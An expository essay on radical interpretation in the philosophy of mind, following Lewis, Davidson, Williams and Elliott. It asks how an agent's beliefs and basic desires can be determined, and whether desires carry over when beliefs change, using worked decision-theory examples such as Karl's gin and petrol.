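# Radical interpretation and what an agent wants after its beliefs change

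## The problem of radical interpretation

In the philosophy of mind and language, radical interpretation is the problem of working out what an agent believes, wants and means, using only facts that do not already mention beliefs, wants or meanings. Donald Davidson named the problem in a 1973 article, and David Lewis replied the next year with his own version. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats Lewis's version as canonical and extends it to AI systems, with goals and models of the world in place of desires and beliefs.

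The problem gets harder when people's beliefs change, because what they want depends partly on what they believe. Usually a change only fills in a detail. But sometimes it is so deep that nothing in their new beliefs corresponds to what they wanted, and then it is unclear what they want, or whether anything settles the question.

### Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks the reader to imagine a man called Karl, about whom we know every physical fact and nothing else. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and what would have happened to him if things had gone differently. From them we must work out Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences.

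Lewis favoured working out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his evidence and behaviour, counting his speech as just more behaviour, and then working out what his words mean. Davidson solved for belief and meaning together. On Lewis's approach, we can therefore ask what an agent wants even if it has no language.

Lewis uses an all-knowing interpreter to ask, of Karl's beliefs and desires, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He was not offering a method, and nobody could interpret a real person this way. He assumed that two Karls exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe or want, and he looked for the constraints that determine the mental facts given the physical ones. He found them in common sense. Everyone tacitly accepts a theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how belief, desire, perception and action are related. For example, people mostly do what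 would get them what they want if their beliefs were true, and mostly believe what their evidence supports. Karl's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make that theory roughly true of him, so he can still be foolish at times.

Pautz, reviewing J. Robert G. Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), describes Sally, one of our ancestors from before language. An enemy throws a rock at her and she steps out of its path. The obvious reading is that she believes the rock is coming at her and wants it to miss. But the step would make equal sense if she believed the rock was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that stepping aside would magically turn it round. Williams rejects this second reading because it makes Sally grossly irrational for no reason. On his theory, the right assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives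 and how she is disposed to act.

### When the best interpretation is the true one

A sceptic could agree with everything so far and still think that Sally might secretly have the strange attitudes, and that the obvious reading is only more likely. A doctor who infers a tumour from a patient's symptoms is in that position. The doctor can reason perfectly and still be wrong, because whether there is a tumour doesn't depend on the evidence for it.

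Interpretationism is the view that to have certain beliefs and desires just is to be best interpreted as having them, so the best interpretation cannot miss any. In 1979 Daniel Dennett wrote that really believing something is no more than having that belief appear in the most predictive interpretation of you. Davidson wrote that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes both and draws out a slightly more cautious thesis, that we can know without investigation that an ideal interpreter's verdicts always match the truth.

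Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis was an interpretationist. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, list his 1974 paper among the classic statements of the view. Byrne leaves him out, on the ground that Lewis cared about how some facts determine others and could have dropped the interpreter altogether. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, thinks the label does more harm than good, because Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour. For Lewis, interpretation is how we work out which inner state is which.

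Lewis's own illustration, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), is a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain state of its circuits counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. In a defective calculator of that model, the same state does something else, but Lewis thought, rightly, that we would still say the number is in the register. Likewise, Karl could want fame although nothing in his own conduct points to it, if he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in human beings generally. Even so, Lewis did not allow that the best scheme could be false. He held that the best overall scheme for Karl's kind is "ipso facto correct".

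The disagreement matters when an agent changes its mind. If contents attach to inner states, a state that survives the change may keep its old content. If they attach directly to the person at a moment, the past matters only insofar as it affects what the person is now disposed to do. Pautz gives a case against relying too heavily on inner states. Suppose lions have produced a certain state in Sally all her life, but once a pebble produces it, and it makes her reach for the pebble. An interpreter who goes by the state's history has to say that she briefly believes a lion is present, though nothing she sees or does fits that belief. That seems wrong, and it suggests that a state should keep its old content only if that content helps make sense of the agent now.

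Lewis also noticed that interpreting someone over time takes more than interpreting them now. A list of attitudes is enough for Karl at this moment, but for Karl at various times we need a general scheme that assigns attitudes to any total physical state he might be in, and that does well across all those times together. We can therefore interpret Karl in two ways, which may give different results. Moment-by-moment interpretation looks for the best assignment to his present state alone, afresh each time, while whole-life interpretation looks for one assignment that makes sense of him both before and after a change.

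Lewis said that if several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the schemes conflict. This is a stronger claim than that we cannot find out what he wants. Similarly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whose work on translation started this line of thought, argued that there is no fact about what a speaker means, so improving our skills would not help. Philosophers disagree about how bad such indeterminacy would be. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what an agent believes, so they think constraints that allow several answers have failed. Byrne and Lewis can both accept some indeterminacy, because two physically identical Karls would be indeterminate in exactly the same way, and the physical facts would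 still settle everything there is to settle.

### Belief, desire and content

To compare rival interpretations, we need a single way of saying what beliefs and desires are about. Ordinary speech is not much help, because the things we say we expect or want seem to be of different kinds. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, points out that he can expect a cat, expect winter, expect to shovel snow and expect fatigue. The usual remedy is to treat the object of every attitude as a proposition, and to define propositions in terms of possible worlds.

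A possible world is a way things could be, complete in every detail. The world we live in is one of them. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so the proposition that it rains tonight is the set of worlds in which it rains tonight. The content of a belief or desire is what it is about, and on this approach that is a proposition. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds therefore have the same content, even if they are worded differently.

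A function P gives each world a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and an agent's degree of belief in a proposition is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. A second function, U, gives each world a utility, a number for how good that world would be, all things considered, by the agent's own standards. An assignment is a pair of P and U attributed to an agent. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so only comparisons between utilities are meaningful. Two assignments that differ only in their zero and unit are therefore equivalent as accounts of what the agent wants.

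With P and U in hand we can say how much someone wants any proposition p to be true. Take the worlds in which p is true and average their utilities, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

D(p) = Σ P(w | p) × U(w), summed over the worlds w in which p is true.

Here P(w | p) is the probability of w on the supposition that p. When p describes something the person could do, D(p) is the expected utility of doing it, and a rational person does whatever has the highest expected utility.

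Suppose Karl grows tomatoes. He assigns a utility of 10 to any world in which they survive the night and 0 to any world in which they die, minus 1 if he spends the evening carrying water. The plants survive if Karl waters them or if it rains. He thinks the chance of rain is 0.25 whether or not he waters. Watering then has an expected utility of 9 and staying indoors has 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.5, so he decides to water. Before he starts, he hears a forecast and raises his probability of rain to 0.95. Staying indoors now has an expected utility of 9.5 and watering still has 9, so he decides to stay indoors.

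His desire to water was a derived desire. It followed from his basic desires and his beliefs, and it disappeared once he no longer held the relevant belief. His basic desires, which U represents, did not change. He still wants living tomatoes and an easy evening. Whenever behaviour changes, an interpreter has to decide whether the agent's beliefs changed while U stayed the same, or whether U itself changed.

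None of this requires Karl to have the numbers in his head. On Elliott's reading of Lewis, we use contents to index inner states much as we use numbers to index temperatures, without supposing that a hot stove contains the number 200. Lewis also said that no real person could store functions as rich as P and U, which describe an idealised version of what people roughly manage. An interpreter might therefore assign Karl probabilities and utilities for worlds he has never thought about.

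### Three ways of revising a picture of the world

Karl's response to the forecast is an example of learning. He had already considered both rain and a dry night, and the forecast moved his probability from one to the other. Lewis's test of whether an assignment fits an agent (roughly, whether it would make sense of what the agent does after any course of evidence) suits changes of this sort, which are the easiest for the interpreter to handle.

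Discovering a new possibility is different, and *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. You assume that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either cold or hot, which makes eight possibilities. Then it occurs to you that it might be misty. You had never considered mist, so you had not given it even a low probability, and your eight probabilities already added up to 1. Classical decision theory does not account for this kind of change. Your desires may be easier to extend to the new possibility than your probabilities. If you wanted a view from the hilltop, you know at once that you don't want mist.

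The remaining kind of change, replacement, means giving up a whole way of describing things. A householder around 1800 might believe, as many educated people then did, that heat is a fluid called caloric, which seeps out of warm houses into the cold. She stuffs rags round the windows to keep the caloric in. Later she becomes convinced that there is no such fluid and that heat is the motion of molecules. This changes her world model, the states, kinds and laws she uses to represent her surroundings. Discovery adds to a world model, whereas she has thrown out part of hers, the part she would have used to say what she wanted.

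She might have wanted the house to be full of caloric, which exists in no world she now takes seriously. She might instead have wanted it to be full of what we would call rapidly moving molecules, or of whatever melts butter and takes the chill off a room, or she might simply have wanted to feel warm. The rags serve all of these desires about equally, both before and after she changes her mind, so we can't tell which she had by watching her at the windows. Other situations would distinguish some of them. For example, if we offered her a drug that makes a freezing room feel pleasant, we could learn from her answer whether she wanted only the feeling.

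Molecular motion and whatever-plays-the-part-of-heat are harder to distinguish, since they always occur together in the actual world and differ only in worlds where something else plays the part of heat. Lewis drew this distinction in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) when discussing causes. He argued that the motion of the molecules, a fairly natural property, melts the butter, and that having-whatever-plays-the-part-of-heat is too miscellaneous a property to cause anything. But the second property seems a rather better description of what the householder wants.

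If replacement is only learning on a large scale, the householder must have ranked worlds with molecules before she had heard of molecules, and it is hard to say what made it true that she had one ranking of them rather than another. Worlds with moving molecules and no caloric were possible all along, and P covers every world, so perhaps she only moved her probability to them. Her old U would then already have ranked those worlds, and we could use it to work out what she wants now. An interpreter can always assign utilities to those worlds, but that doesn't show that she had that ranking. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* faces a related difficulty with discovery. If a proposition is a set of worlds, it is not obvious which worlds belong to it before a person's awareness grows and which belong to it after.

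When an agent has replaced its way of describing the world, is there a fact about what it now wants, and if so, what makes it a fact? Two answers are worth testing. The first is that the old desire carries over in a definite way, because a single assignment makes the best sense of the agent both before and after the change, and its U specifies what the agent wants. On this answer, the householder wanted a warm house all along, as shown by what she would have done at any point if someone had explained molecules to her. The second is that several contents fit everything she did and would have done equally well, the constraints on interpretation don't single one out, and by Lewis's own rule her desire is indeterminate between them.

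Lewis would have resisted the rival answer, at least in its strongest form. He wrote in 1974 that if anyone proved to him that two quite different interpretations could satisfy every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing. But he granted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, different compromises can be equally good, and he gave the muddled desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. Someone halfway through giving up her worldview may be closer to the thief than to someone whom an interpretation fits perfectly.

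## Fit: how beliefs change while basic desires stay fixed

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, sketched a small model of how a single pair of P and U can fit someone both before and after they learn something. He warned that he had oversimplified, but the model gives an exact condition that P and U must meet to fit Karl over time. It is therefore the natural place to look for a reason to think that his basic desires survive a change of mind.

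### The model

In this model, P represents how Karl would form beliefs in response to any evidence he might receive, not just his current beliefs. We can therefore think of it as the opinions he would start from if he had no evidence at all.

Let e be a proposition describing a whole stream of evidence, everything Karl has seen, heard and smelt up to some point. To find out what he believes after e, we throw out the worlds in which he doesn't receive that evidence and scale up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1:

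P(w | e) = P(w) / P(e) if e is true in w, and 0 otherwise.

Philosophers call this conditionalising on e. It leaves the ratios between the surviving worlds as they were, and it does not touch U. Now suppose that e would put Karl into a certain total physical state, S. Lewis interprets S as consisting partly of the beliefs P(· | e), where the dot stands for any proposition, and partly of the desires that follow from those beliefs together with U:

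Dₑ(p) = Σ P(w | p and e) × U(w), summed over the worlds w in which p and e are both true.

P and U rationalise a piece of behaviour after e if the desires they give Karl after e rank it at least as high as anything else he could do. P and U fit Karl if any evidence e he might receive would put him into a state that would cause behaviour P and U rationalise after e.

The words "whatever evidence" matter because the agent never gets most of that evidence. Elliott imagines that Karl is afraid of clowns. The circus never comes to town, so Karl never runs from a clown, but he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, and that disposition is part of having the fear. An interpreter who looked only at what Karl has actually done would miss it.

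### Gin and petrol

In an example adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams, Karl has poured himself a drink from a bottle labelled gin, not knowing that someone has refilled the bottle with petrol. He values a world in which he drinks gin at 10, one in which he drinks petrol at −20, and one in which he leaves the glass alone at 0. He thinks the probability that the glass holds gin is 0.95, and we can assume that choosing to drink would give him no evidence about what is in it. Drinking is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, so he wants to drink.

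As he lifts the glass he smells petrol. Suppose P gives this smell a probability of 0.855 if the glass holds petrol and 0.005 if it holds gin. Worlds with gin and the smell then have a total probability of 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00475, and worlds with petrol and the smell have 0.05 × 0.855 = 0.04275. Conditionalising on the smell rules out every world without it, and gin worlds make up a tenth of the remaining probability. Drinking is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, so he puts the glass down.

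Karl's derived desire to drink has reversed, but U has not changed. Gin is still worth 10 to him and petrol −20. The same P and U imply that if he had smelt nothing unusual, his probability for gin would have risen above 0.99, drinking would have been worth about 9.8, and he would have drunk. Anyone who attributes this P and U to Karl is committed to both predictions, though only one of the two situations occurs.

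Ordinary speech can make this harder to see. Karl wanted to drink the stuff in the glass, which was petrol, so in a sense he wanted to drink petrol. Lewis thought that everyday reports of belief and desire often mix what is in someone's head with facts about their surroundings. In Elliott's example, Karl watches a stranger creep through the shadows. The stranger is Bernard, so we may say that Karl believes Bernard is creeping about, even though Karl has no idea who it is. P and U leave such facts out because they are supposed to explain why Karl lifts the glass and why the smell stops him, and that explanation depends on his having taken the petrol for gin.

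### Why near-enough rationality will do

Lewis thought an inner state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Philosophers usually call this view functionalism. Elliott explains that, on this view, contents are labels for positions in a network of causes. Numbers label temperatures in a similar way, by mirroring which things are hotter than others.

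Karl's inner states have causes and effects. The smell turns one state into another, and the new state makes his hand put the glass down. We label the states with pairs of P and U whose mathematical relations match these causal relations. When the smell moves Karl from one state to the next, conditionalising the old state's label on the smell should give the new state's label. The new state has its content because of its causes and effects, so we don't use that content to explain why it has those effects.

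Lewis knew that real people don't conditionalise perfectly or always choose the best option. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he argued that this doesn't threaten his account, because the common-sense theory that defines belief and desire is itself a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality". Suppose Karl smells the petrol, gets caught up in conversation and absent-mindedly takes a sip. If an assignment of beliefs and desires had to rationalise everything he does, we would have to say that he wanted petrol at that moment, or that he had stopped believing it was petrol. But the common-sense theory includes what everyone knows about distraction, so we can say, as anyone who saw it would, that he slipped.

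This tolerance has limits. The same paper, *Reduction of Mind*, allows for a man whose mental states have thoroughly abnormal causes and effects, but Lewis thought that stories about states that habitually break the rules eventually stop making sense. At some point the states do not deserve the names "belief" and "desire", and he was content to leave that point vague.

*Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker 2004) shows why a stricter standard would fail, using the version of Lewis's theory that starts from language. On that version, we interpret a person's whole theory of the world by looking for things, properties and relations that would make it true. If we required complete truth, a single false belief would leave all her words without reference. Someone who was wrong about caloric would then have had no true beliefs about butter either. So we have to look for the interpretation that comes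 closest to making her theory true, and accept that she has some false beliefs.

However, tolerance lets an interpreter dismiss something as a slip when it might be a change in what Karl wants.

### What the later state inherits

So far we have assumed in the gin story that Karl's U is the same after the smell as before it. Elliott points out that Lewis's condition can be read without this assumption, and he distinguishes two principles that are easy to conflate.

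Under the partial principle, a state counts as the pair P and U only if people in that state would do what is best by P(· | e) and U after receiving any evidence e. This connects a state with what people would do next, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the state they would be in when they did it. That later state might fit P(· | e) and U but also fit some quite different pair, and the principle gives us no reason to prefer the pair that continues the earlier interpretation.

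Another interpretation of Karl's state after the smell is that he is still 95 per cent sure that the glass holds gin, but gin is now worth −5 to him. Drinking is then worth 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−20) = −5.75, so he puts the glass down. If we know only that he put it down, this interpretation fits the evidence as well as the obvious one.

More evidence would cause trouble for it. Suppose a chemist tests the glass and, to everyone's surprise, shows beyond doubt that it holds gin. On the obvious reading Karl would now drink, since gin is worth 10 to him. On the rival reading he would refuse, since even certain gin is worth −5. If he would in fact drink, the partial principle already excludes the rival. (A charitable interpreter might also complain that Karl ought to have taken some notice of the smell, but that is a point about what it is reasonable to believe.)

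We can build a better rival. The smell was 171 times as likely if the glass held petrol as if it held gin, so on the obvious reading it multiplied the odds in favour of petrol by 171. Suppose instead that it left Karl's odds at 19 to 1 for gin and multiplied the badness of petrol by 171, from −20 to −3,420. Drinking is now worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−3,420) = −161.5, so he puts the glass down. This time the chemist can't help us choose between the readings, because on either one Karl will drink if further evidence favours gin over petrol by more than 18 to 1, and otherwise he won't.

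A bet on what is in the glass could still distinguish the two interpretations, unless the interpreter also made money matter 171 times as much to Karl in worlds where the glass holds petrol. Lewis had a more thorough method for constructing rival interpretations, which swaps worlds that are alike in the agent's evidence and behaviour. But even the simpler rival used here shows that a pair of beliefs and desires can match every choice Karl makes about the glass from now on and still misdescribe how the smell affected him.

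The full principle closes this gap by adding that if Karl's earlier state was P and U, and the smell took him to his present state, then his present state is P(· | smell) and U. An interpreter who has settled that gin was worth 10 and petrol −20 when Karl poured the drink must assign the same values after the smell, which rules out both rivals. Elliott thinks Lewis always intended this. Lewis wrote that he had only one principle of fit because he had built the others into his definitions, and the link between earlier and later states is one of them. The principle also requires any interpretation of Karl now to come from some earlier P, with the same U, by conditionalising on what he has learned since.

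However, the full principle only guarantees that U stays the same, not that we had the right U to begin with. We could say that petrol was worth −3,420 to Karl from the start, and that when he poured the drink he was surer that it was gin than we supposed, at odds of 3,249 to 1. Drinking was then worth about 8.9 to him. After the smell his odds fell to 19 to 1 and drinking was worth −161.5. His U never changed, he conditionalised perfectly, and he did just what the ordinary Karl does. We can reject this reading only by saying that it is odd for a man to be so certain about a bottle and so terrified of what else might be in it, which may be true but is not an objection about fit.

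### One moment or a whole life

The full principle is a form of whole-life interpretation, which links our readings of an agent at different times. On the whole-life reading, the smell changed Karl's mind about the glass because it was evidence of petrol. Moment-by-moment interpretation needs no such link, so it would let us combine the ordinary reading of Karl before the smell with the dread of petrol afterwards. On the combined reading, Karl's opinion about the glass did not change when he smelt petrol, but his horror of petrol happened to grow 171-fold at that moment. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the smell of petrol changed his values when a strong smell of lemons would not have.

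Whole-life interpretation also lets us predict more. If U can change freely over time, we can interpret a man who drinks, refuses and drinks again on exactly the same evidence by giving him a new U each time. Knowing what he wants at noon would then not help us predict what he will do at one o'clock.

Elliott argues that updating on evidence is part of the role that makes a state a belief. Being in Karl's present state partly consists in having come from a state in which different evidence would have led him elsewhere. Elliott therefore objects to Hattiangadi's 2019 picture of interpretation as a vote, in which one voter ranks assignments by how well Karl's beliefs match his evidence, another by how well his attitudes make sense of his behaviour, and another by how natural their contents are. None of these rankings depends on what Karl would have done if he had smelt nothing, which Elliott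 thinks matters to what Karl believes now.

He also shows how easily choices mislead if we ignore what the agent learns. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path and someone is riding towards him in his lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to keep going and let the other rider go round him, and his last is to stop. Economists and philosophers have often assumed that we can find out which of two options someone prefers by seeing which they would choose if those were the only two. To test whether Karl prefers keeping going to stopping, we would therefore remove the option of changing lanes. This will affect what he does only if he finds out about it, and when he does, he may well suspect that the other rider can't change lanes either. Then he will stop. His preference between keeping going and stopping has reversed, but his basic desires are the same, and it would be a mistake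 to infer from his stopping that he had wanted to stop all along.

Lewis's writings support both views. In 1974 he let Karl's beliefs and desires vary with time and asked only that Karl's behaviour at a given time make sense in light of the beliefs and desires he has then, though Lewis did use Karl's past evidence to limit what Karl could now believe. By 1980 Lewis was plainly stating the whole-life view. In a passage that Elliott quotes, he says that an initial set of opinions and a system of basic values are yours if you are disposed to act as the pair recommends, would have been so disposed had your life gone differently, and no other pair comes closer.

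The momentary view still has some merit. Lewis believed that a person persists through time by being made up of momentary selves, and that strictly speaking these selves do the thinking. If the Karl of this instant is the one with the desires, it seems strange for them to depend on what an earlier Karl wanted. A related argument doesn't rely on any theory of persons. If two people are now exactly alike inside, but one has always disliked gin and the other has only just started to, surely they both dislike it now.

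Lewis's general scheme, described in his 1983 postscripts, respects much of this. It assigns beliefs and desires according to Karl's current physical state, so two people of the same kind in the same state want the same things, whatever their histories. The rest of his life, and the lives of others of his kind, matter only in choosing the scheme. Suppose people usually get into Karl's present state by smelling petrol, and usually leave it when someone reassures them. Then the state is a belief that there is petrol in the glass, joined to an ordinary liking for gin, even in a person who got into it through a blow to the head. That seems the right way to combine the two views, but it means that Karl's own past matters less to what he wants now than the phrase "whole life" suggests, and that much depends on there being a usual way into the state.

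### When basic desires change

Lewis listed "change of basic values" among the things his 1983 model left out. He doubted that the omissions affected his argument that fit alone allows far too many interpretations. But leaving out changes in basic values matters a great deal if we want to know what someone wants after a change, because the full principle assumes that U is the same before and after.

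He thought that basic values could change. In 1974 he mentioned that training may affect them, and that someone may or may not have learned to like raw eel. By 1994 he described the whole system of beliefs and desires as changing under the impact of perception and also spontaneously. *Supposition and Choice* explains that the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey named two ways an option's expected value can change. A doxastic change comes from a change in the probabilities, and a valuational change comes from a change in the underlying values. When the expected value of drinking fell from 8.5 to −17 because of the smell, the change was doxastic. If it had fallen to −5.75 because Karl had gone off gin, the change would have been valuational.

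Many apparent changes in basic desire are really changes in belief. Someone who has learned to like raw eel may always have wanted to enjoy his dinner, and has only found out that eel is now a way to do that. His U ranked worlds by how much he enjoyed his food, and it still does. Other changes are harder to explain this way. Suppose a man who cared nothing for his neighbours for years begins to help them, and would go on paying for their medicine even if he were sure he would never hear how they got on. The pleasure of helping doesn't explain that, and it is much more natural to say that he now wants something new. An interpreter could keep U constant by supposing that he always wanted his neighbours to do well from a certain date onwards, but hardly anyone would believe that he wanted that the year before.

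If we admit such changes, no single pair fits the man throughout his life, and we need some way to tell when U has changed. Otherwise an interpreter could explain away every awkward choice as a change of values, and we would be back with moment-by-moment interpretation. We should therefore presume that U is inherited, and drop that presumption only when letting U change makes much better sense of the person. Elliott's wording leaves room for this, since he says that the later state should have the inherited interpretation "all else equal".

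Suppose that Karl now refuses gin everywhere, even from sealed bottles that a chemist has tested in front of him. Under the old U, drinking is worth more than abstaining whenever he gives gin a probability above two thirds. To keep that U, we would have to say that he doubts every one of these bottles, against all his evidence. Perhaps he was recently ill after drinking gin and expects to be ill again. In that case his beliefs have changed, and the old U, specified in more detail, always ranked gin followed by illness below abstaining. We can test this by convincing him that the gin didn't cause his illness. If he still refuses, the best explanation is that he no longer likes gin. As a rule, better evidence can reverse a change that came from belief but not a change in basic desires.

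The rule has an exception when someone is certain, because conditionalising can never raise a probability of zero. A man who is certain that all gin is poisoned will keep refusing it even when given evidence that it is safe, just as a man who hates the taste will. To tell them apart, we would have to look at what else they do, such as whether they try to stop their friends from drinking it.

The householder who gave up caloric is a harder case than Karl. The full principle keeps U fixed when someone changes state by taking in evidence. So it settles what she wants now only if she learned about molecules in that way and her U already ranked worlds she had never considered. If she didn't conditionalise, the principle doesn't apply to her, and we can at most presume that her U stayed the same. Elliott stresses that Lewis expected common-sense psychology to offer few settled answers about unusual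 cases, and people seldom replace their picture of the world. So there may be no definite answer to whether her change of belief was close enough to ordinary learning for her old desires to carry over.

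## Rival assignments that fit equally well

The rival readings of Karl and the petrol had to be adjusted to fit a bet about the glass. Lewis found a method for constructing rivals that need no such adjustment. It turns any reasonable assignment that fits Karl into a perverse one that fits him exactly as well, and no bet will distinguish them.

### Swapping worlds

Each possible world settles everything Karl will ever see, hear and do. Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if they are exactly alike in these respects, however much they differ in other ways. We can sort all the worlds into classes of equivalent ones.

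Fit depends only on how an assignment ranks the things Karl could do, given evidence he might have. A proposition about what he does or what he sees is true in every world of a class or in none of them. We can therefore work out the value of some behaviour b after evidence e without looking inside any class. We need only each class's total probability, P(K), and its average utility, A(K), in which the more probable worlds count for more:

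Dₑ(b) = Σ P(K) × A(K) ÷ Σ P(K), where both sums run over the classes K in which b and e are true.

Two assignments that give every class the same total probability and the same average utility make the same behaviour rational after the same evidence. Within a class, the probabilities and utilities of individual worlds can vary as long as those two numbers stay the same. The easiest way to vary them is to give each of two worlds in the class the other's probability and utility.

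Suppose Karl has some medicine that his nephew overseas needs, and he can post it or keep it. To keep things small, suppose there are only four worlds:

| World | What happens | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Karl posts the medicine, his nephew recovers and writes to thank him | probability 0.4, utility 10 | probability 0.1, utility 0 |
| w2 | Karl posts the medicine, a thief takes it, the nephew dies, and the thief forges the same letter | probability 0.1, utility 0 | probability 0.4, utility 10 |
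| w3 | Karl posts the medicine and it comes back undelivered | probability 0.1, utility 2 | the same |
| w4 | Karl keeps the medicine | probability 0.4, utility 3 | the same |

The thief goes on forging letters for the rest of Karl's life, so w1 and w2 belong to the same class. On the ordinary reading, that class has a total probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and an average utility of (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 8. The swap changes neither number. On either reading, posting the medicine is worth (0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.6 = 7 and keeping it is worth 3, so Karl posts it. But on the swapped reading, he thinks the theft is four times as likely as the recovery, and he hopes for the theft.

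The argument also needs bad worlds to swap with, and Lewis thought there were plenty. Any decent world is equivalent to some in which everything Karl doesn't observe is horrible, and to some "counterinductive" worlds, in which the patterns he has observed break down wherever he isn't looking. By choosing the right swaps, an interpreter can interpret Karl as expecting the patterns to fail, wanting the horrors, or both.

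Lewis conjectured, but did not prove, that fit would still not single out one assignment in a less simplified model. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, sets out the steps Lewis skipped and mostly agrees with the conjecture. For example, letting Karl's probabilities be vague or slightly incoherent only adds candidates.

### Why a change of belief does not expose the rival

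New evidence doesn't help us tell the swapped reading from the ordinary one. Suppose Karl posts the medicine and the letter arrives. On the ordinary reading, his probability that his nephew has recovered rises from about 0.67 to 0.8. On the swapped reading, his probability that the thief has succeeded rises in the same way. His expected utility rises from 7 to 8 on both readings, so he is equally pleased. Conditionalising on evidence rules out whole classes of worlds, never part of one, because Karl's evidence is the same throughout a class. The ratio between the probabilities of w1 and w2 therefore stays as the interpreter set it.

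Karl could fly out to see his nephew. If he found a grave, the letters would no longer fool him, so w2 is not equivalent to any world in which he makes the trip and meets his nephew. But each such world is equivalent to some world in which he makes the trip and an impostor greets him, and the interpreter can swap those two instead. Better tests require more far-fetched deceptions, but fit does not depend on how far-fetched they are. Asking Karl what he hopes for won't help either, since his answer is more behaviour. If he says he wants his nephew to live, the interpreter can say that he is lying or that his words don't mean what ours do.

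The swapped reading also passes the strict test for whole-life interpretation, because its U is the same before and after the letter and its P changes only by conditionalising. So if the householder gave up caloric by taking in evidence, her old U carried over, but so did the U of every swapped reading of her. Each of these U's assigns her definite wants now that she believes in molecules, and those wants differ.

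Elliott considers two ways in which we might still tell the rivals apart. One depends on changes in basic values. If these happen at random, interpretation gets harder, because Karl's earlier states then tell us less about his later ones. But suppose that people who are confident of being loved gradually come to care more about whoever loves them. Two readings of a man might predict the same behaviour at the start of a love affair, although on one he will grow surer that he is loved and on the other surer that he isn't. They would predict different behaviour a year later, since only on the first would he have come to care more about the woman. Elliott doubts that people's values change regularly enough for this to remove most of the rivals, which seems right. Still, in this case a change in what someone wants would help us find out what he wanted before.

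Beliefs and desires may instead be separate inner states, which we could imagine recombining. Elliott takes a class of three worlds with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and utilities 3, 6 and 9, so the average utility, weighted by probability, is 7. A rival assignment with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and utilities 7, 7 and 5 also averages 7. But combining the original beliefs with the rival's desires gives an average of 6, and combining the rival's beliefs with the original desires gives 4.5. An interpreter who knew how Karl, the person being interpreted, would act if his desires changed but his beliefs didn't might therefore be able to rule this rival out.

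Pure swaps pass even that test. Suppose the interpreter reverses the original numbers, so that the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the utilities are 9, 6 and 3. He can make the same exchange in every belief state and every desire state that Karl could be in, so every combination keeps its original average. Attaching contents to inner states, as Lewis preferred, therefore rules out many rival assignments, but not the one on which Karl hopes for his nephew's death.

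### A Karl who cares only about what is near him

J. Robert G. Williams, whose theory favours the obvious reading of Sally, describes a swapped reading that involves no cruelty. In his example, from *Representational Scepticism* (2016), Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. The ordinary explanation is that he believes he lives in a normal world and would rather be rich in it than poor.

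On the rival explanation, Karl believes that things behave normally only inside a bubble around him, a few hundred miles across. He would rather be rich in a bubble world than poor in one. He is almost certain that the world isn't normal throughout, and if it is, he doesn't care which normal world he is in. This explains equally well why he hits the seesaw. Williams argues that the method works for everything Karl does, provided the bubble is big enough to include whatever reaches his senses and whatever he does directly.

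Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the bubble Karl as having very little belief in events beyond his surroundings and no interest in them. If he posts medicine overseas, he expects the parcel to leave and a letter to come back, and he wants the letter. When the letter brings news of a flood, he learns something about what reaches him inside the bubble but nothing about floods. He can revise his beliefs this way all his life without ever believing or wanting anything about the places the letters describe.

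Williams takes this as an argument that if beliefs and desires are whatever best rationalises choices in the light of evidence, people cannot think about the distant world at all. Most of us would sooner reject that account of beliefs and desires than accept the conclusion. The argument doesn't depend much on how we calculate expected utility. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it would merely be a sign of. His original sketch of the argument does not work on that theory, but Williams shows how to repair it.

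### What preferences can settle

Many decision theorists have thought that choices reveal much more than this. In *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, Schwarz asks how far knowing which of any two acts someone is disposed to choose limits the pairs of P and U on which the preferred act always has the higher expected utility. Decision theorists have proved several representation theorems showing that, if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, only one P and one U will do (apart from changes in the zero and unit of utility). This seems to contradict Lewis directly.

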